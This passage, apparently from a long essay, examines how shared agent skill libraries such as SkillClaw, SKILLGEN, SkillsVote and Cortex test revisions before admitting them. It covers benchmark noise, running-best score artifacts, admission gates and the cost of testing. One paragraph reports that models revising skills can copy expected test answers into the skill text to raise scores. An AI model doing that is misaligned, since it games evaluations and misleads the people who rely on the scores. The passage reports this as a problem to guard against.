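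Tasks graded only as pass or fail require even more runs. If the results with and without the skill differ on a fifth of the tasks, the tester needs about five times as many tasks as in the one-run column. The three to five test requests that Anthropic recommends for each skill can therefore reveal an obvious failure but not a small average loss.

A test aimed at a particular instruction can find some faults in far fewer runs. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes recording which of a skill's instructions the tests have exercised, because a successful task doesn't show this. A tester who saw that no task had asked for files outside the usual folder could write a task that did, and might catch the fault in github-actions-templates on the first run.

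## Shared libraries that update themselves, and tests for admission

Detecting a small loss takes hundreds of runs. Most skill authors won't pay for that many, but the users of a popular skill produce them in their ordinary work. Some research systems collect these runs and use them to revise a library that all the users share. Mistakes spread through such a library as fast as corrections, so its quality depends heavily on the test each revision has to pass.

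### How SkillClaw revises a library overnight

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system of this kind for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. It repeats five steps every day:

1. During the day, users work with their own agents. The system records each session in full, including the request, the agent's actions, any error messages and the final answer.
2. The system groups the sessions by the skills the agents used, with a separate group for sessions that used none.
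3. A model reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or change nothing.
4. At night, the system picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions and runs them with both the old and the new version. A model compares the outcomes, looking at task success and how stable the runs were, and accepts the new version if it did better.
5. The system sends accepted edits to every agent for the next day. It keeps rejected edits on file but doesn't deploy them.

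The full session records can expose a bad command that agents worked around, such as react-codeshift, even if no user reported it. Pooling sessions across users also helps show where a skill works and where it fails. If a skill succeeds for five users and fails for three, the differences between their tasks and machines are clues to the cause. A single user rarely produces enough sessions for this. However, sessions without the skill usually involve different tasks, so they can't serve as a baseline.

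The editing model's instructions are sensibly cautious. The model must consider whether the skill, the agent or the environment caused a failure, prefer small edits, and leave alone any part of the skill that successful sessions support. The last rule can protect bad parts of a skill as well as good ones. Every session with the backup skill would appear to succeed, so the model would leave the faulty command in place.

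### Gains on nights when nothing changed

Ma, Yang and colleagues simulated a deployment with eight users over six days. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long tasks in six categories, four of which they report. Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max filled every role: it ran the users' agents, wrote the edits and judged them. These are the scores for each day, in percent:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
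|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 34.55 | 34.55 | 34.55 |
| Creative work | 11.57 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 |
| Safety | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |

Ma, Yang and colleagues report no drop in any score, and argue that the deployed library "does not degrade over time" because the nightly check admits only improvements. Judging by their log of the nightly decisions, part of this pattern may have a different explanation.

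Five times, the system had no new text to test in a category and reran the unchanged library. Three of these retests were in social interaction. They are marked "Reject" in the log, and the score did not change. The other two scored higher than before and are marked "Accept." These were the search retest on the third night, just before that score rose from 30.00% to 34.55%, and the safety retest on the fourth night, just before that score rose from 24% to 32%.

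So the second part of the search gain and all of the safety gain appeared without any new change to the skills. Together they make up 12.55 of the 36.38 points gained across the four categories, or just over a third.

The daily scores therefore seem to show the best result so far. Agents working through tasks of 15 to 50 steps would be unlikely to score exactly 60.34% five days in a row. A running best can never fall, and it tends to rise by chance even if the library never changes. If an unchanging library's nightly results varied randomly with a standard deviation of five points, the best of six would be, on average, 6.3 points above the first.

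Noise could plausibly produce a rise of eight points here. The benchmark averages ten tasks per category, so the rise is smaller than the effect of one task going from zero to full marks. Scores can also change sharply because a critical error reduces a task's score to zero.

Other researchers have measured this noise directly. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested one unchanged set of agent instructions twice on the same tasks and got scores 3.3 points apart. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), rerunning the same team of agents on 20 problems changed about a third of the outcomes. At that rate, an unchanged team would beat its earlier score by two or more successes roughly 28% of the time. The paper's system admits a new skill if it leads by about two successes. Its designers kept this threshold loose because a stricter one would be hard to reach with so few problems.

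Luck may not be the best explanation for the safety result. On each of the first three nights, the validator accepted edits to skills for working with Git, a tool for storing and sharing code. None of these edits changed the score at the time. The later retest may have detected a benefit that earlier tests missed, but one higher score isn't enough to be sure.

The remaining gains, of 6.33, 7.27 and 10.23 points, followed real edits on the first night. The edits make sense; in search, for example, agents got a new skill with an instruction to confirm that a file exists before trying to read it. But the score of an unchanged library moved by as much as eight points, so one score before an edit and one after it are weak evidence for gains of this size.

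A smaller test gives clearer evidence that edits can help. Ma, Yang and colleagues based three requests on failures they had already seen, and one round of revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details that a skill can easily supply, such as the right output path.

Such details may be correct only in the benchmark. The one edit accepted for creative work added a skill that checks a folder called `/tmp_workspace`, where the benchmark puts its files. Outside the benchmark, the skill could make agents look for a folder that the user doesn't have.

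Even without noise, the nightly check couldn't guarantee that the library never gets worse. It uses tasks from one day that relate to the edited skill, so it can miss damage to other tasks. Agents can also choose a new skill over an older one that suits the job better, and a correct instruction can go out of date. To test the claim, someone would have to run the first and last versions of the library several times each on the same tasks, using only tasks that weren't used in the revisions.

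The validator rejected new text on 13 of the 19 occasions when there was any to test, and accepted it on the other 6. But nobody planted edits of known quality among the candidates, so the trial can't show how many of these decisions were right.

### Who sets the test, and who grades it

Many systems test less than SkillClaw does. Li lists the admission checks of 35 methods for building or managing skills. Nine have only an indirect check or none. Li lists only one, SkillOpt, as measuring usefulness on *held-out* tasks, which are kept separate from those used to write the skill.

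The table compares SkillClaw with three other systems. SKILLGEN writes a skill from an agent's records, SkillsVote maintains a large library, and Cortex is Giampieri's tool for programmers who use Claude Code.

| System | Source of the test | Grader | Held-out tasks at admission | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw | The day's user sessions | A model | No | None reported |
| SKILLGEN | Part of a benchmark's practice tasks | The benchmark's scoring | Yes at first, but later revisions use the results | 5 of 80 scores fell on new tasks |
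| SkillsVote | Records of finished tasks, with no new runs | A model, helped by any feedback in the record | No | None reported |
| Cortex | Problems fixed in the programmer's own sessions | A script saved with each task | No | Kept none of 25 useless or harmful items, and 2 of 4 good ones |

In theory, SKILLGEN's *verification gate* is the strictest of the four. A model writes a skill from one part of the practice tasks, and an agent attempts the rest with and without it. The net gain is the number of tasks the skill fixes minus the number it breaks. After up to eight rounds of revision, SKILLGEN picks the version with the largest net gain. It accepts that version only if the gain is at least two tasks and at least 5% of the tasks tested; otherwise, the agent gets no skill.

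Ma, Huang and colleagues show why a shared library needs some test for admission. By the eighth round, the newest version scored 3.1 points below the no-skill baseline on average, while the best version found up to then scored 8.1 points above it. The Optimizer's Curse probably inflates the second figure. But in these runs, a library that always installed the newest version would have been worse than no library.

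The gate also stopped some clear failures, including a skill that would have lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%. But it accepted five skills that then lowered scores on new tasks, although chance may account for some of these losses. Only an accepted skill can change a score, and 55 of the 80 scores changed, so the gate accepted between 55 and 80 skills. The five were therefore between 6% and 9% of the accepted skills.

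In a separate test on chemistry problems, an accepted skill cut Mistral-Nemo's score from 43.3% to 20.0%. It corrected three wrong answers but made ten correct ones wrong. If SKILLGEN divided the 30 practice problems in its usual way, the gate tested the skill on only nine of them. On nine tasks, a skill that changed a third of the outcomes but had no overall effect would show a net gain of two or more by chance about 19% of the time. Repeated revisions give such a skill more chances to pass.

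SKILLGEN gives equal weight to fixing a task and breaking one. On unfamiliar household tasks, one accepted skill fixed 51 of Llama-3.1-8B's failures and broke 57 of its successes. SAGE, the stricter acceptance rule from Wang and colleagues, lets a library's owner weight each broken task as heavily as λ fixed ones. Among the tasks where only one of the two versions succeeds, the new version must then succeed on more than λ/(1 + λ), or more than two-thirds when λ = 2.

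SkillsVote takes its evidence from tasks that agents have already done. A model splits the record of each task into parts and judges whether each part succeeded and whether the credit belongs to a skill, the agent's own exploration or something in the environment. Only a success that produced a reusable discovery can lead to an edit, so an unrelated network failure, for example, can't change a good skill. But a skill that keeps failing will also stay unchanged until an agent finds a way around the problem.

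The main description of *SkillsVote* includes no step that runs an edited skill before adding it to the library. SkillsVote still did better than a simpler method that turned finished tasks into skills without first working out why they had succeeded. The researchers tested both methods with three OpenAI models on two sets of programming tasks. SkillsVote raised the overall score in all six combinations, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, while the simpler method lowered it in three. Gains this small could partly be chance, and scores still fell on some groups of tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 scored 40.7% without skills and 34.0% with the SkillsVote library.

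SkillsVote also filters the library for each task. Before the task starts, another agent searches the library and selects only the skills that seem relevant. On the hard tasks, when agents were given the whole library, tasks that improved added 3.3 points to the score and tasks that got worse subtracted 6.7. With the filter, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points. Even with the filter, the overall score fell in three of the six combinations when the library consisted of 10,000 selected public skills.

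Cortex is the only one of the four that its developer tested on items with known answers. Giampieri gave it 20 pieces of useless advice, 5 harmful items and 4 good ones. Some were skills, which the agent can choose to open, and others were rules, short instructions that load automatically when the agent reads certain files.

Cortex kept none of the useless or harmful items, but Giampieri concludes that the experiment did not show whether Cortex can detect harm. The agent never opened the useless items or the two harmful skills, so those could not do damage. The three harmful rules did load, but mostly for tasks that the agent was already failing. One of them broke a task that had passed without it, and Cortex still reached no verdict.

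Other admission tests could usefully copy its rule of crediting or blaming an item only when the item's text has reached the agent. In 198 attempts, the agent's list included skills that were always available, but the agent never opened one. If a tester compares two versions of a skill that the agent ignores, any difference in the score is noise.

Xia and colleagues propose a more general arrangement in which each skill would come with criteria for judging its use, such as a test case or a change that should appear in a file. A separate verifier would check these criteria without relying on the agent's own account, and return "passed," "failed," "inconclusive" or "verifier error." "Inconclusive" would suit a night when a library scores higher but nothing in it has changed. Xia and colleagues did not measure how often such a verifier would be wrong.

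Few products work this way yet. Xia and colleagues compared eight systems in October 2026 and found that only two, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had a complete, documented way to check skill-specific criteria. Using it is optional in both systems.

Human approval can fail too. Xia and colleagues submitted two complete rewrites of a skill to the agent Hermes, one valid and one malformed, and the approver's preview failed in the same way for both. Approving the valid rewrite installed text that the preview hadn't displayed. A later check blocked the malformed one.

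Checking skills after admission can make up for some errors in the admission test. The system in *FlowEvo* (2026) tests a skill when it enters the library and keeps comparing results while agents use it. When the researchers deliberately reversed 20% of the pass and fail results used for admission, success on household tasks fell only from 85.6% to 83.8%. Results varied between repeated runs by about that much or more, so the real loss could be larger or zero.

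### Tests and records that travel with a skill

A user who copies a skill's folder normally gets the instructions without the evidence that they work. Authors could put test cases in the same folder. For the backup skill, a test case might be a small database with 500 rows, a request to back it up, and a script that restores the backup elsewhere and counts the rows. Anyone who installed the skill could then run the test with their own model.

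Existing tools support part of this. According to Xia and colleagues, Claude Code's optional evaluation workflow runs a skill on dedicated tests and applies graders written for that skill. OpenAI describes a similar workflow for Codex that runs a set of prompts written for the skill, checks the record of each run with scripts, and saves an assessment against a list of criteria.

An author's tests are likely to share the author's mistakes, as the backup skill's check for a non-empty file did. Tests based on real failures can be better. Cortex, for example, turns a problem that a programmer has just solved into a task it can rerun, and the sessions in SkillClaw could supply similar tasks from many users.

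A model that sees the expected answers while revising a skill may also copy them into the text, raising the score without improving the procedure. *GRASP* (2026) checked 106 model-written libraries for such leaks and found 30 specific values from practice tasks, all inside examples, but no answers from the held-out tasks among the instructions. A registry could guard against leaks by publishing some test cases and keeping others private.

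Test results need their own record, because they apply only to the conditions of the test. Here is an invented record for the faulty backup skill:

```
Skill:     back-up-database, version 1.0
Date:      November 20, 2026
Setup:     model A, agent program B, PostgreSQL 17
Task:      back up a database with 500 rows
Runs:      20 with the skill, 20 without
Opened:    in 20 of the 20 runs with the skill

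Check                          With skill   Without
backup.sql is not empty        20/20        20/20
Restored copy has 500 rows      0/20        19/20

Failures:  the --schema-only option saves no rows
```

The second check reveals the fault, and the no-skill baseline shows that the skill caused it. Readers can tell from the version and date whether the skill has changed since the test. The owner of a copy can use the note on failures to find which line to fix, even if the copy can't receive updates.

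The record should include the model because results can change greatly with a new one. One set of four skills and rules that Cortex built raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 66.7 points, but raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6 because Sonnet already followed most of the project's conventions. When Cortex retested the four items with Sonnet, it marked two as removable.

Testing with a single model can also make a useful skill look useless. *Beyond Gain* (2026) used three models to identify tasks on which a skill produced a clear gain for at least one model. Testing with only one of the models identified 61% to 74% of these tasks, while testing with two identified 85% to 90%. The extra models were informative mainly when the user's own model already scored well without the skill, as it did for about 36% of the library.

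Agents could fill in much of such a record automatically, but their logs often omit which version of a skill they used. Xia and colleagues found this gap in the documented logs of Claude Code and Codex, which can otherwise link a skill to the results of the agent's actions. GitHub's Copilot CLI avoids the problem by keeping the text that the agent loaded. The research system *SkillWiki* (2026) stores a skill's origin, versions and results together. Its developers followed one skill from creation to retirement, but did not measure whether the records helped agents do better work.

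None of the five large registries that Zhou and colleagues list appears to publish records of this kind. The marketplace for website skills, which tests its connections every six hours, comes closer, but a working connection doesn't mean that an agent can complete a task.

### When a test is worth its cost

Good records cost money, and the cost of testing a skill is the same whether ten people use it or ten thousand. The harm from a faulty skill grows with the number of users. A rough calculation can show when a test pays for itself:

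expected saving per user = p × d × u × L × h

Here p is the chance that the skill is harmful, d is the chance that the test detects a harmful skill, and u is the number of times each user will run the skill. L is the share of runs that fail because of the skill, and h is the harm each failure causes.

Suppose that one skill in ten is harmful, the test catches 80% of harmful skills, each user runs the skill ten times, and a failure costs $5 of the user's time. If a harmful skill causes 5% of runs to fail, the expected saving is

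0.10 × 0.80 × 10 × 0.05 × $5 = $0.20 per user

Detecting a loss of this size takes about 200 runs, by the earlier estimate for tests with graded scores. At $0.50 a run, the test costs $100 and pays for itself once the skill has 500 users. The same calculation gives very different results for larger and smaller losses.

| Average loss | Runs | Cost of the test | Saving per user | Users needed to break even |
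|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | $25 | $0.40 | 63 |
| 5 points | 200 | $100 | $0.20 | 500 |
| 2 points | 1,240 | $620 | $0.08 | 7,750 |

Halving the loss quadruples the number of runs and halves the saving per user, so the test needs about eight times as many users to break even. Under these assumptions, none of the tests in the table would be worthwhile for SkillClaw's eight users, but all of them would be worthwhile for react-modernization if each of its 8,800 installs represented one user.

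The price of a run is an assumption, but SKILLGEN offers a comparison. Ma, Huang and colleagues estimate that making and checking one skill took an average of 5.6 million tokens and cost about $8.20 at April 2026 prices for GPT-5.4-mini. At that rate, $0.50 buys about 340,000 tokens. Runs with a leading model would probably cost more, and the owner would have to pay again for each additional model and each revision of the skill.

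The cost of a failure matters even more. If each failure destroyed data worth $5,000, the 5-point test would pay for itself with a single user. A targeted test can also cost far less than the tests in the table. Running the backup skill once and trying a restore costs about $0.50. It makes sense to test the instructions that could do the most damage first, and to pay for a broad comparison only if the skill passes.

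A shared library can also get much of its testing from ordinary use. SkillClaw sends an accepted edit to every agent at once, so the next day's sessions include no one on the old version to compare against. If the system instead gave the new version to a random half of users, it could compare the two groups and withdraw the edit if the new version did worse.

Reliably detecting a drop of five percentage points in a skill's success rate takes about 500 runs of each version. If everyone used the skill twice a day, eight users would need about two months to produce those 1,000 runs, while 1,000 users would need half a day.
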